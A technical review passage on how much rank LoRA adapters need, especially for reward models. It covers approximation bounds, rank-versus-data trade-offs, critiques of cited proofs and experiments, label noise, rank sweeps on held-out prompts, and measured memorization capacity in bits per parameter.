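Prefix tuning, another alternative, leaves the weights unchanged and trains m extra vectors for the model to attend to. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) compares it with LoRA at one fixed context. LoRA can add at most r new directions and prefix tuning at most m, with further limits set by the context. The method that can add more directions can express everything the other can. This result doesn't determine which method is better across many prompts at once.

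### How much is lost below the exact-match rank

Exact matching is a strict standard. Full training changes every weight a little, so the gap will probably have full rank even if nearly all of the change lies in a few directions. The size of the singular values that the adapter has to leave out matters more than whether the match is exact.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives a lower bound on this loss for a linear model in which the new task uses directions orthogonal to the old one. The bound depends on the target's intrinsic dimension, which is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. A rank-r adapter misses at least a fraction 1 − r/(intrinsic dimension) of the target's squared Frobenius norm. If the target has 100 equal singular values, its intrinsic dimension is 100 and a rank-16 adapter misses 84% of the squared norm. If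 the singular values are 5, 2 and 0.5, the intrinsic dimension is 1.17 and a rank-1 adapter misses only about 15%.

But raw singular values can also mislead, because a direction in the weights has no effect if the task's inputs have no component along it. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) accounts for this in a single attention head with an adapter on its query matrix.

In such a head, the current token has a query activation h, and each available token has a key vector. An update M to the query matrix changes the attention scores by βKMh, where the rows of K are the keys and β is a scaling constant. Softmax turns the scores into attention probabilities. Conangla Planes compares these with the attention probabilities under a full-rank target update Δ*, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of target to adapted probability, averaged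 under the target probabilities, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The argument first relates KL to the error in the scores. Let d be the vector of score errors after subtracting their mean, since adding a constant to every score doesn't affect softmax. If every target probability is at least a, then

(a/2e²) · min(‖d‖², ‖d‖) ≤ KL ≤ min(‖d‖²/4, √2·‖d‖)

Small errors count quadratically and large ones only linearly, because a probability that is already near zero can't fall much further.

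The next step averages the squared score error over the task. Let G_in be the average of hhᵀ, which measures how strongly the task's queries use each direction. Let G_out be the average of β²KᵀK, computed after subtracting the mean key, which measures how strongly each direction of the update's output affects the scores. If keys and queries are independent, the smallest mean squared score error at rank r is

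T_r = Σ_{j>r} s_j( G_out^(1/2) · Δ* · G_in^(1/2) )²

This is the task-weighted tail energy. It is the classical sum of squared leftover singular values, applied to the update after weighting it by the task's keys and queries. Putting the two steps together, Conangla Planes proves that the smallest average KL at rank r, written KL_r here, satisfies

c · min(T_r, √T_r) ≤ KL_r ≤ min(T_r/4, √(2T_r))

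The constant c depends on a and on how much the keys and queries vary across inputs.

### A large direction that the task never uses

Suppose the target update acts on three separate directions, and the keys weight all of them equally.

| Direction | Singular value of the update | Root-mean-square query activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

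The first direction is by far the largest part of the update, but every query on this task is orthogonal to it. A rank-1 adapter that keeps the largest singular value of the raw update captures only this direction. The remaining squared score error is therefore 0.4² + 1² = 1.16, the same as with no adapter, and the upper bound on KL is 0.29.

The weighted version keeps direction 3 instead. This lowers the squared error to 0.16 and the bound on KL to 0.04. On this task, the weighted adapter matches the target's attention exactly at rank 2, while truncating the raw update needs rank 3 to do the same.

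For a reward model, the relevant task is the set of prompts and responses it will score. An adapter that is exact on the comparison data can still be wrong on other text. If RLHF produces responses whose queries use direction 1, an adapter without that direction will miss a component ten times larger than any other part of the update.

### How far apart the bounds are

Both bounds depend on the same T_r, but their constants differ greatly. Conangla Planes gives an example with a = 0.01, in which a moment constant for the queries equals 3 and no input's keys weight any direction more than five times as strongly as average. The upper bound can then be about 20,000 times the lower bound.

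That factor applies when score errors are large. For small errors the factor is about 3,600, so the best average KL for the rank-1 adapter in the example above is between 0.00001 and 0.04. A T_r of at most 0.04 guarantees an average KL of 0.01. But the lower bound rules out a rank only if T_r exceeds about 20,000, so it rarely proves that a rank is too small.

The gap grows with the length of the text. Attention probabilities sum to 1, so over 500 tokens the smallest can't exceed 0.002. With the other constants unchanged, the factor reaches at least 100,000. Conangla Planes offers two alternatives for such cases. The first replaces the squared error with the variance of the score errors under the target attention. If these errors never differ by more than 1 between tokens, the constants are 0.37 and 0.72, so the bounds are within a factor of two of each other, but the lower bound applies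 only to adapters that meet this condition. The second is a lower bound that includes only the tokens receiving most of the attention.

The assumptions are also restrictive. Keys and queries come from the same text, so they are rarely independent. A second theorem does not assume independence, but its constants must hold for every adapter of the given rank. When both queries and keys have adapters, their ranks add, and the upper bound gains an extra term that no known method can compute in general. Llama models also rotate queries and keys by position, so the single-matrix formula doesn't apply directly. Calculating T_r requires Δ*, so one has to train a high-rank adapter before finding out whether a smaller one could have replaced it.

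### When softmax lowers the required rank

Softmax can also reduce the rank an adapter needs, because different scores can produce nearly the same attention probabilities. For example, the scores (10, 0) and (20, 0) both put almost all the attention on the first token. Conangla Planes constructs a family of targets with k contexts where matching the scores exactly requires rank k, but rank k − ⌊k/3⌋ is enough to get arbitrarily close to the limiting attention probabilities. For k = 30, that is rank 20 instead of 30.

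The construction reduces the required rank by grouping contexts in threes. Suppose there are four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the target attention is split equally between A and B in the first context, A and C in the second, and A and D in the third. The natural scores for these three patterns are linearly independent, so they need rank 3. The construction instead uses the following scores, evaluated at a scale of 10,000.

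| Context | A | B | C | D | Resulting attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 19.8 | −20 | −20 | 60% A, 40% B |
| 2 | 10,100 | 9,900 | 10,100 | −30,100 | 50% A, 50% C |
| 3 | 10,100 | 9,900 | −30,100 | 10,100 | 50% A, 50% D |

The first row is exactly 0.001 times the sum of the other two, so the table has rank 2. As the scale increases, the split in the first context approaches 50–50.

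For this family, the theorem also shows that no rank below k − ⌊k/3⌋ works. Another family does slightly better, since rank 4 is enough for seven contexts, but Conangla Planes doesn't show that 4 is the minimum. Both families are artificial, and the scores in the table would require enormous updates. The reduction in rank is therefore unlikely to matter much for ordinary adapters, but it shows that the rank of the scores can be higher than the rank attention needs.

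### What a single score requires

None of the results on attention limits the error in the model's final output. A change in one head's attention passes through the value and output matrices, the feed-forward blocks and all later layers. These can amplify or cancel the change, so even a large error in one head's attention might have no effect on the reward.

A reward model is in one respect easier to match than a whole transformer. Matching the transformer means reproducing 4,096 numbers at every token position. A reward model produces one number per response, and comparisons use only the difference between two of these numbers. Two networks with very different hidden states can therefore be equivalent as reward models.

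The weighting by G_in and G_out can be used to estimate how much easier it is. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that, for one adapted layer, the tail formula gives the exact minimum of the mean squared error under any fixed weighting of the layer's outputs. To apply this to rewards, we replace the keys with g, the gradient of the score with respect to the adapted matrix's output. If updates are small and g and h are independent, the smallest mean squared error in the score from one matrix at one token position is approximately T_r with G_out equal to the average of ggᵀ.

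If the gradients span s directions, T_s is zero, which agrees with the earlier finding that ranks above s add nothing to first order. If the gradients span every direction but lie mostly along a few, T_r can still be small at a low rank. This calculation is only a guide, because gradients and inputs come from the same text, errors add up over many positions and matrices, and large updates change the gradients themselves.

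If no adapter matches the target exactly, realizability fails, but the approximation error may still be small enough not to matter. For example, if an adapter's rewards are within 0.2 of the target's everywhere, its preference probabilities are within 0.1 of the target's.

The size limits from the covering argument can add to the approximation error at any rank. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) shows this for a linear model with squared error. If the gap has Frobenius norm 3 and the update's norm can't exceed 1, the excess error is at least (3 − 1)² = 4 times the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. The bound is weak if the task barely uses some direction, because this eigenvalue is then near zero. But the best unrestricted update can also become very large in such directions, as *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* points out. If inputs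 typically have size 0.01 in some direction, changing the output by 1 along that direction requires an update of size 100.

### Whether training finds the adapter

These are all existence results. Zeng and Lee explicitly set aside optimization and generalization, and Conangla Planes does not claim that gradient descent reaches the best adapter of a given rank.

An adapter may be able to express a function that training cannot reach. If A and B both start at zero, training never changes either matrix, because each one's gradient contains the other as a factor. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by starting A at random values, which doesn't change the set of functions the adapter can express.

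The adapters in the existence proofs also differ from those that training usually produces. The ReLU construction uses very large biases to turn most of the network into a linear map, and it computes updates by inverting products of frozen matrices. Gradient descent starts from the pretrained model and generally makes much smaller changes. It may find a different adapter that works as well, as it did at small ranks in the width-16 experiment, or it may find none. Zeng and Lee report that current methods for training LoRA might be suboptimal.

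*Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) analyses gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and derives the loss that training reaches at each rank without assuming a particular network architecture. It criticizes the earlier error bound for not depending on rank. That criticism isn't quite right, because the rank determines which singular value appears in eᵢ. The more important difference from that bound is that the paper's results describe the outcome of a specific training algorithm.

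A rank-16 reward model could therefore perform badly for any of three reasons. Its function class may contain no good reward function, training may have failed to find one, or 100,000 comparisons may have been too few to identify it. A high training loss suggests one of the first two, and raising the rank helps only if the class was too small. If the training loss is low and the error on new comparisons is high, the likely cause is estimation error, which a higher rank could make worse.

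## Choosing the rank when data are limited

Each extra unit of rank lets an adapter capture one more direction of the target update, but it also adds d_out + d_in parameters that can fit noise in the data. The best rank depends on how much of the update lies along the remaining directions and how much data is available to estimate them.

### A worked trade-off

The trade-off is easiest to calculate in trace regression. Each example is a matrix X of independent standard normal entries, and its label is the sum of the products of matching entries of X and Δ*, plus noise of variance σ². The expected squared prediction error of an update Δ, beyond the noise, is then ‖Δ − Δ*‖_F². The best rank-r update misses the singular values after the r-th, and each fitted parameter adds about σ²/n, as in ordinary regression with more examples than parameters. Therefore

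error(r) ≈ Σ_{j>r} s_j² + r(d_out + d_in)σ²/n

Raising the rank from r − 1 to r reduces the error only if s_r² exceeds (d_out + d_in)σ²/n.

Suppose the target is a 100 × 100 matrix with singular values 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, and σ² = 4. Each unit of rank then adds 0.4 to the estimation error at n = 2,000 and 0.008 at n = 100,000.

| Rank | Approximation error | Total at n = 2,000 | Total at n = 100,000 |
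|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.383 | 1.78 | 1.391 |
| 2 | 0.383 | **1.18** | 0.399 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 1.33 | 0.157 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 1.64 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 2.00 | **0.043** |
| 6 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.064 |

The best rank is 2 with the smaller dataset and 5 with the larger one. The target's own rank is r* = 6, but its last direction is too small to estimate even from 100,000 examples. With more data, it also becomes safer to err upwards. At n = 100,000, rank 8 has 1.5 times the lowest error and rank 2 has nine times. (If the task uses some directions more than others, the singular values should be those of the task-weighted update.)

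For a likelihood such as Bradley–Terry, the standard estimate is that fitting p parameters to n comparisons adds p/(2n) to the expected log loss. In the running example, a rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices would add 12.5. A constant reward function has a loss of only 0.69, so by this formula, it would be better to train no adapter. The formula is too pessimistic here, since adapters with more parameters than comparisons do learn. In that regime, how much extra rank raises expected loss depends on which of the many possible fits training produces.

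### Is the best rank r*?

Arunan claims that the best rank is exactly r* and that the error grows in proportion to r above r*. The claim is based on upper and lower bounds of order r·d/n for a d × d matrix, with an extra logarithmic factor in the upper bound.

The upper bound holds only if the excess loss near the target is at least λ‖Δ − Δ*‖_F² for some λ > 0. Without this curvature, the proof gives only the slower rate √(r·d·log n/n). In the scalar-head case, λ is zero because updates orthogonal to the head don't change any scores. The bound's constant also includes the fourth power of the limit on input size. For trace regression, Arunan sets that limit to √d, which multiplies the upper bound by d², so the upper and lower bounds agree in r and n but not in d.

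The lower bound can't be right as stated. It implies that if the target has rank r*, every estimator whose output has rank at most r has a worst-case error of at least a constant times r·d/n, even when r is far above r*. But an estimator limited to rank 64 can still return a rank-8 matrix, so raising the rank limit can't increase the lowest achievable error. The bound also conflicts with another of Arunan's theorems, in which an estimator achieves an error of r*·d/n, up to logarithmic factors, for every r ≥ r*.

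The proof is mistaken because it builds a large set of hard-to-distinguish targets with rank r, when the theorem allows only rank r*. Replacing r with r* corrects the result and removes the conflict. The bound is then also consistent with the classical work on trace regression by Negahban and Wainwright (2011), which Arunan adapts and in which the error scales with the rank of the unknown matrix.

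The remaining claim is about empirical risk minimization, which picks the rank-r update with the lowest training loss. In an idealized version, we observe Δ* plus a matrix of independent noise entries of variance σ²/n, and the best rank-r fit keeps the r largest singular values of the sum. Those beyond the first r* come from noise. Because the fit picks the largest noise directions, each adds about 4dσ²/n to the error, twice the amount in the worked example. So too high a rank does hurt this estimator, and the error grows roughly linearly with the extra rank while r is small compared with d. But with abundant data, doubling the rank from r* to 2r* triples the error in this model, whereas under Arunan's corollary it would double.

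Arunan's simulation uses d = 64, r* = 4 and n = 2,000. The error falls from 0.462 at rank 1 to 0.334 at rank 4, then climbs to 1.831 at rank 32. The simulation averages each input matrix multiplied by its label and truncates the result to rank r, instead of minimizing the training loss. This shortcut adds error from the randomness of the inputs, which doubles the noise variance here. Random-matrix theory predicts an error of about 1.83 at rank 32 with the doubled noise and 0.92 without it. The simulation therefore confirms the U-shape for a truncated estimate but provides little evidence about empirical risk minimization.

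### A penalty that selects the rank

Adding a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the update's singular values, avoids the extra error from choosing too high a rank. In the idealized model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and sets those below that amount to zero. The largest singular value that noise alone produces is about 2σ√(d/n), which in the worked example is 0.89 at n = 2,000 and 0.13 at n = 100,000. A threshold just above these values keeps about two directions at the smaller sample size and five at the larger, which are the best ranks in the table. In Arunan's simulation, the penalized estimator's error stays at 0.265 for every rank from 4 to 32.

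A LoRA user can get a similar penalty from ordinary weight decay. Among all pairs (B, A) with a given product, the smallest value of (‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F²)/2 is the nuclear norm of BA. Penalizing the squared Frobenius norms of A and B therefore penalizes the nuclear norm of the update. The match is only approximate for AdamW, the usual optimizer, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

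### The 168 fine-tuning runs

Arunan also fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million), at eight ranks with seven random seeds each. The tasks were SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same. Every run used 500 training examples, no weight decay and the same learning rate. These are some of the average validation losses:

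| Rank | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MRPC | RoBERTa, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.403 | 0.601 | 0.440 |
| 8 | **0.385** | 0.584 | 0.326 |
| 32 | 0.400 | **0.574** | **0.271** |
| 64 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.319 |
| 128 | 0.519 | 0.637 | 0.642 |

Arunan describes all three curves as U-shaped. The difference between the best rank and rank 128 is significant for both models on SST-2 (p = 0.016) but not on MRPC. With seven paired seeds, 0.016 is the lowest p-value a two-sided permutation test can give, so rank 128 was worse with every seed. Choosing the best rank from the same runs exaggerates the difference somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain a loss that more than doubles for RoBERTa.

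Whether estimation error caused the rise is less clear. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the loss rises by only 0.018 between ranks 8 and 64, then by 0.116 between ranks 64 and 128. If the loss grew linearly with rank, these two increases would be similar. RoBERTa's loss at rank 128 is close to log 2, the loss from predicting a probability of 50% every time, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 65%. An overfitted model usually makes confident mistakes and can have a loss well above log 2. RoBERTa's results look more like several runs failed to learn.

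The fixed learning rate is a plausible cause. Arunan kept the factor α/r at 1, so each extra pair of adapter vectors adds to the update, and the same learning rate produces larger steps at higher ranks. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, point out that people have to retune the learning rate whenever they change the rank, because it is unclear how the best value scales with rank. Training losses would help settle the question, but Arunan reports only validation loss and accuracy.

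### When training makes extra rank harmless

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Batra, in *Spectral Dynamics of Low-Rank Adaptation*, presented at ICML in 2026, reach the opposite conclusion about excess rank. They study gradient flow, the idealized form of gradient descent. If the target update has singular values λ_j, those of the learned update at time t are approximately

s_j(t) ≈ λ_j · tanh²(λ_j·t/√2)

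Each direction reaches half its final size λ_j at about t = 1.25/λ_j, so larger directions are learned first. In the worked example, the directions of size 3, 0.2 and 0.05 reach this point at t = 0.4, 6.2 and 25. Directions that the target lacks stay near zero, so extra rank does no harm. The exact times depend on the initialization, but the order should hold more generally. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* also finds that, in matrix factorization, gradient flow from a small initialization ends near the optimum, and that a smaller initialization lowers the final error.

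These results assume that training fits the target itself, but in practice it fits noisy labels. The update with the lowest training loss then includes noise directions, which also grow largest first. At n = 100,000, the largest noise direction in the example has size 0.13 and reaches half that size at about t = 10, after the five useful directions have reached half of theirs. At n = 2,000, it has size 0.89 and reaches half that size at t = 1.4, before the true directions of size 0.5 and below reach half of theirs. Early stopping can therefore limit the effective rank, but it can't separate signal from noise of the same size.

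Karuturi and colleagues disagree with Arunan in large part because they analyse the path training takes, while Arunan analyses the update with the lowest training loss at each rank, however one finds it. A rank-64 adapter whose training stops early may never get near the overfitted solution that Arunan's theorem describes.

The training path also depends on the optimizer. *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* finds that under Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes its matrix updates, all singular values of BA grow at nearly the same rate. The adapter would then learn noise directions at the same time as useful ones, so early stopping would be a poor substitute for a low rank.

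### Reading the rank from a gradient

Karuturi and colleagues also propose a way to choose the rank before training. Compute the gradient G₀ of the loss with respect to the frozen weight matrix, and pick the largest r for which

s_r(G₀)² ≥ C/n

In trace regression with unlimited data, G₀ is −Δ*, so the rule becomes s_r² ≥ C/n. With C = (d_out + d_in)σ², this is the cutoff from the worked example. Doubling C has the same effect on the cutoff as halving the data. Karuturi and colleagues report that in tests on BERT, Llama-3-8B and an image model, the rule matches or beats AdaLoRA, which redistributes rank between matrices during training.

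For reward models, it seems sensible to train the new scalar head alone before computing G₀. If the head starts at random values, the initial gradients mostly reflect a random direction, and if it starts at zero, they are all zero. Even after this training, the gradient for a matrix directly before the head has rank 1, because each of its columns is a multiple of w. The rule would therefore never choose more than rank 1 there, which agrees with the scalar-head calculation.

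An alternative is to train at a high rank and count how many directions the update uses. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* finds that trained updates occupy a much smaller subspace than their nominal rank allows. But unused rank isn't always safe to remove. In *LoRA-Lens*, the share of the rank that carries meaningful weight falls during training from 100% to between 43% and 83%. The value matrices lose two to three times as much as the query matrices, yet one of their adapter factors is 30 to 350 times more sensitive to changes. Cutting the adapters with the most unused rank could therefore remove the most important ones.

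### Extra rank and bad local minima

A higher rank can also keep training from getting stuck at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss but a distant solution is better. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* that sufficient rank removes such minima for one adapted matrix trained with weight decay.

Let α_k and β_k be the smallest and largest curvature of the training loss along directions of rank at most k, where k is at least r + r*. Here r* is the rank of the update that minimizes the penalized training loss, which can differ from the rank of the true update. Zhang and colleagues state their condition through the constant δ = (β_k − α_k)/(β_k + α_k), and it simplifies to

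r/r* > (β_k/α_k − 1)²

If the largest curvature is twice the smallest, any rank r above r* is enough. If it is three times the smallest, r must exceed 4r*, and if it is ten times the smallest, r must exceed 81r*.

Weight decay acts as a nuclear-norm penalty, and under the theorem's conditions every local minimum gives the same update, whatever the rank. So once the rank is high enough, raising it further doesn't make the trained model better or worse. This doesn't contradict Arunan's result that too high a rank does harm, because that result concerns an estimator without the penalty.

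The curvature condition is hard to meet with few comparisons. Suppose that a reward depends approximately linearly on the update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Once k orthonormal output directions are fixed, an update of rank at most k has 4,096k free parameters, and keeping each comparison's loss unchanged imposes one linear condition on them. With 100,000 comparisons and k ≥ 25, there are more parameters than conditions, so some nonzero update leaves every training loss unchanged. The smallest curvature is then zero and the theorem gives no usable rank, which already happens at r = 24 with r* = 1.

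### Noisy comparisons

Annotators often disagree, which makes small directions harder to estimate. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, argues that a low rank protects against wrong labels because the adapter lacks the capacity to memorize them. The theorem says that when

n > r(d_out + d_in − r)

there are some label assignments that no rank-r update can fit exactly. The right-hand side is the dimension of the set of rank-r updates. Steele notes that the theorem only proves that such assignments exist, and that for classification it is a qualitative guide, since a classifier needs only to put examples on the correct side of a boundary.

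With 100,000 comparisons and an adapter on one matrix of width 4,096, the condition holds up to rank 12. In the running example, the corresponding count is 2.5 million even at rank 1, so the argument cannot rule out memorization at any rank. It could apply if the adapter covered a single matrix or the dataset were far larger.

In Steele's experiments with DistilBERT on AG News, a topic-classification dataset, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the training labels when many of the labels were wrong. Ranks 32 and 64 came close to fitting them all even with 40% corrupted. Ordinary LoRA training still reached 91.5% accuracy with 30% of the labels corrupted. Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show that LoRA resists noise better.

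Steele also derives a best rank that falls with the share η of wrong labels. If the approximation error shrinks like r^(−2a), the best rank is proportional to

( n / (d(1 + η)) )^(1/(2a + 1))

With a = 1, this predicts that going from clean labels to 30% noise lowers the best rank by only 8%. Steele's sweep found a best rank of about 8 at 30% noise, but it tested only ranks that were powers of two, at a single noise level, so it couldn't have detected this change.

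Random flips probably matter more for comparisons than this formula implies. If people prefer a response 60% of the time and 30% of the labels are flipped, the recorded preference is 54%. The lead over 50% falls from ten points to four, so detecting it takes about six times as many comparisons. When preferences are close, flips multiply the effective number of comparisons by about (1 − 2η)². At η = 0.3, 100,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 16,000 without flips, and with a = 1 the best rank falls by almost half.

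Steele tested only random label flips, but annotators can also disagree without error or share a bias. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people will sometimes split on responses of similar quality, and neither choice is wrong. If annotators tend to favour longer responses, a low-rank adapter can easily learn that consistent pattern, so limiting the rank won't remove the bias.

Errors in the frozen model can also act like noise. In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a single attention layer with a rank-1 adapter and find that the quality of pretraining affects fine-tuning through one effective noise term. If this also holds at higher ranks, a better base model would lower σ² in the worked trade-off and make smaller directions worth fitting.

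Label noise also affects when to stop training. In Steele's theory, the model learns clean patterns before it memorizes wrong labels, and the loss curves at rank 8 show this order. But the formula for when the model switches to memorizing doesn't fit the experiments. The predicted time is proportional to 1/s_r, where s_r is the r-th singular value of a matrix built from the clean gradients. Because s_r is smaller at higher ranks, the switch should happen later, but Steele reports that it happens earlier. The stopping time therefore has to be chosen with validation data at each rank.

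### A rank sweep with held-out prompts

None of these formulas can set the rank of a real reward model, because they depend on singular values, noise levels or constants that nobody knows in advance. Measuring performance on held-out comparisons at several ranks is more reliable, provided that those comparisons are really new.

Suppose again that the 100,000 comparisons come from 16,667 prompts, with six for each. If one holds out 20% of comparisons at random, almost every held-out comparison shares its prompt with the training data. The model may have seen that A beat B and B beat C, and can then get A against C right by memorizing scores for those responses. This favours high ranks, which have more room to memorize. The following procedure avoids the problem:

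1. Assign whole prompts to training, validation and test sets, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. Keep near-duplicate prompts together.
2. Train the scalar head alone, then adapters of rank 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 on the same matrices.
3. Tune the learning rate separately at each rank, and use validation loss to decide when to stop. Keep weight decay the same across ranks at first, then vary it for the best few.
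4. Repeat the leading settings with several seeds, since Arunan's results varied much more between seeds at rank 128 than at the best rank.
5. Compare two ranks by the difference in their validation losses on each prompt. Choose the lowest rank whose average loss is within one standard error of the best, calculated across prompts.
6. Measure the chosen model once on the test set.

If both training and validation loss rise at high ranks, the learning rate is probably wrong. If only the validation loss rises, earlier stopping or more weight decay may work just as well as lowering the rank.

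Choosing among several models on the same validation set introduces some error, but this error doesn't depend on the size of the adapters. Training the head and five ranks at three learning rates each gives 18 candidates. Suppose the 1,667 validation prompts are independent of training, each candidate's stopping time is fixed in advance, and the model is selected by its error rate on those prompts. Then, with 95% probability, the chosen model's error rate is within about nine percentage points of the best candidate's. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Choosing among ten checkpoints per run as well raises the limit only to about ten points.

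The sweep is also worth repeating on a quarter of the training prompts, because in the worked trade-off the best rank rises with the amount of data. If the best rank is 4 with a quarter of the prompts and 16 with all of them, the higher rank may well help only when there are enough comparisons to estimate the smaller directions, and a larger dataset would justify trying rank 64 again.

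## Comparing the capacity term with what trained adapters store and fit

In the capacity term, the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to r(d_out + d_in), so rank serves as a measure of how much an adapter can learn. A rank sweep is a poor check on this, since held-out loss also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. Measuring how much information an adapter can hold is a more direct check.

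### Storage in bits per parameter

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorize random text. They built sequences of 64 tokens and drew each token uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. A language model that gives a sequence x the probability p(x) can compress it to −log₂ p(x) bits. No model can compress such sequences below 704 bits on average without having seen them, so Tan and colleagues count the saving as memorized bits:

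m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

For example, if the adapted model compresses a training sequence to 100 bits, the adapter has stored 604 bits of it. The adapter's capacity is the largest total number of bits stored across several dataset sizes. On 1,024 sequences outside the training set, the measured storage stayed below 0.25 bits per sequence, so the stored bits come from the training data.

The total an adapter stores levels off as the dataset grows. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, a rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits when trained on 2,048 sequences and 653,000 bits when trained on 8,192, although the larger set contains 5.8 million bits. The table gives results for the same model after 256,000 training steps. The last column is the product of the two before it.

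| What is trained | Rank | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | – | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8,800,000 |
| Adapters on all matrices | 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| Adapters on feed-forward matrices | 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| Adapters on all matrices | 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| Adapters on attention matrices | 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| Adapters on all matrices | 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |

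Adapters therefore store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two larger pretrained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored 2.0 to 2.5. These are all lower bounds because storage was still rising slowly when training ended.

The covering count for the running example allows for much more. Even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, log N(ε) comes to 19.1 per parameter, or 27.6 bits, roughly ten times what Tan and colleagues measured. Using the measured figure would not rescue the bounds, however. If 2 bits per parameter replaced the 16 in Zhu and colleagues' bound on the generalization gap, the bound for rank 16 would fall from 47 to 17, when the gap can't exceed 1. (The replacement isn't rigorous either, because a lower bound on storage can't stand in for an upper one.)

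### Does rank track storage?

For a fixed set of matrices, storage can be predicted fairly well from the parameter count. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, total storage grew roughly as r^1.13 between ranks 1 and 16. Multiplying the rank by 16 therefore multiplied storage by about 23, compared with the factor of 16 expected if storage were proportional to the parameter count.

Rank is a poor guide to how much an adapter stores when the adapters are on different matrices. Three adapters in the table have about 37,000 parameters each, and the one with the highest rank stores the least. Per parameter, the feed-forward adapter stores 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter, more than four times the 0.53 stored by a rank-3 attention adapter of about the same size. Training difficulties may explain part of this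 larger gap, because the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate and stored nothing at a higher one. Tan and colleagues suggest that placement matters because a feed-forward adapter changes the hidden state at a position directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions.

So describing an adapter's capacity requires the number of parameters per unit of rank and the type of matrix, as well as the rank. The covering bound includes the number of parameters, but it can distinguish types of matrix only through the Lipschitz constants and size limits inside the logarithm.

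Storage also depends on the frozen model's output scale. On a randomly initialized copy of the small model, a rank-16 adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter, because the output layer's scale was so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. After Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number to rescale the output, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, above the 2.96 for the pretrained model with the same change. A reward model trains its head w, which sets the output scale, so it shouldn't have this limit. The result also shows that storage doesn't measure usefulness. A random network can store as much arbitrary data as a pretrained one, but few people would expect it to make as good a reward model from 100,000 comparisons.

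Another study seems to disagree about how storage grows with rank. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on invented phone numbers and false facts. Higher-rank adapters remembered more, but the amount remembered per parameter peaked at a low rank. The researchers measured how many tokens an adapter could learn while its recall stayed above a fixed threshold. They used at most 20,000 tokens, which is at most about 340,000 bits with the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B, one of their two models. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-2 adapter on all of that model's matrices could hold 10 million bits. Their adapters therefore probably failed long before storage ran out, because training hadn't made the facts easy to recall.

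Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, also found that an adapter can appear to have stored a text but be unable to reproduce it. The reduction in loss on memorized text closely followed a power law in the rank and the text's length. But even when the average loss was low, a few tokens often had a probability below 50%, and one wrong token was enough to make the rest of the output diverge from the text.

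### Eighty million bits for 100,000 labels

At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-16 adapter in the running example can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Tan and colleagues give the same estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each comparison label carries at most one bit, so 100,000 labels carry at most 100,000 bits. The rank-16 adapter can hold 800 times that amount, and even a rank-1 adapter can hold 50 times that amount.

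Thinking Machines used a calculation of this kind in *LoRA Without Regret* to explain why small adapters can match full fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. If the reward for each attempt gives about one bit of information, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough capacity, and it did as well as full fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning provides far more information, roughly one bit per token, and low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning after a number of steps that depended on the rank. *Bits That Count* also uses capacity limits to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

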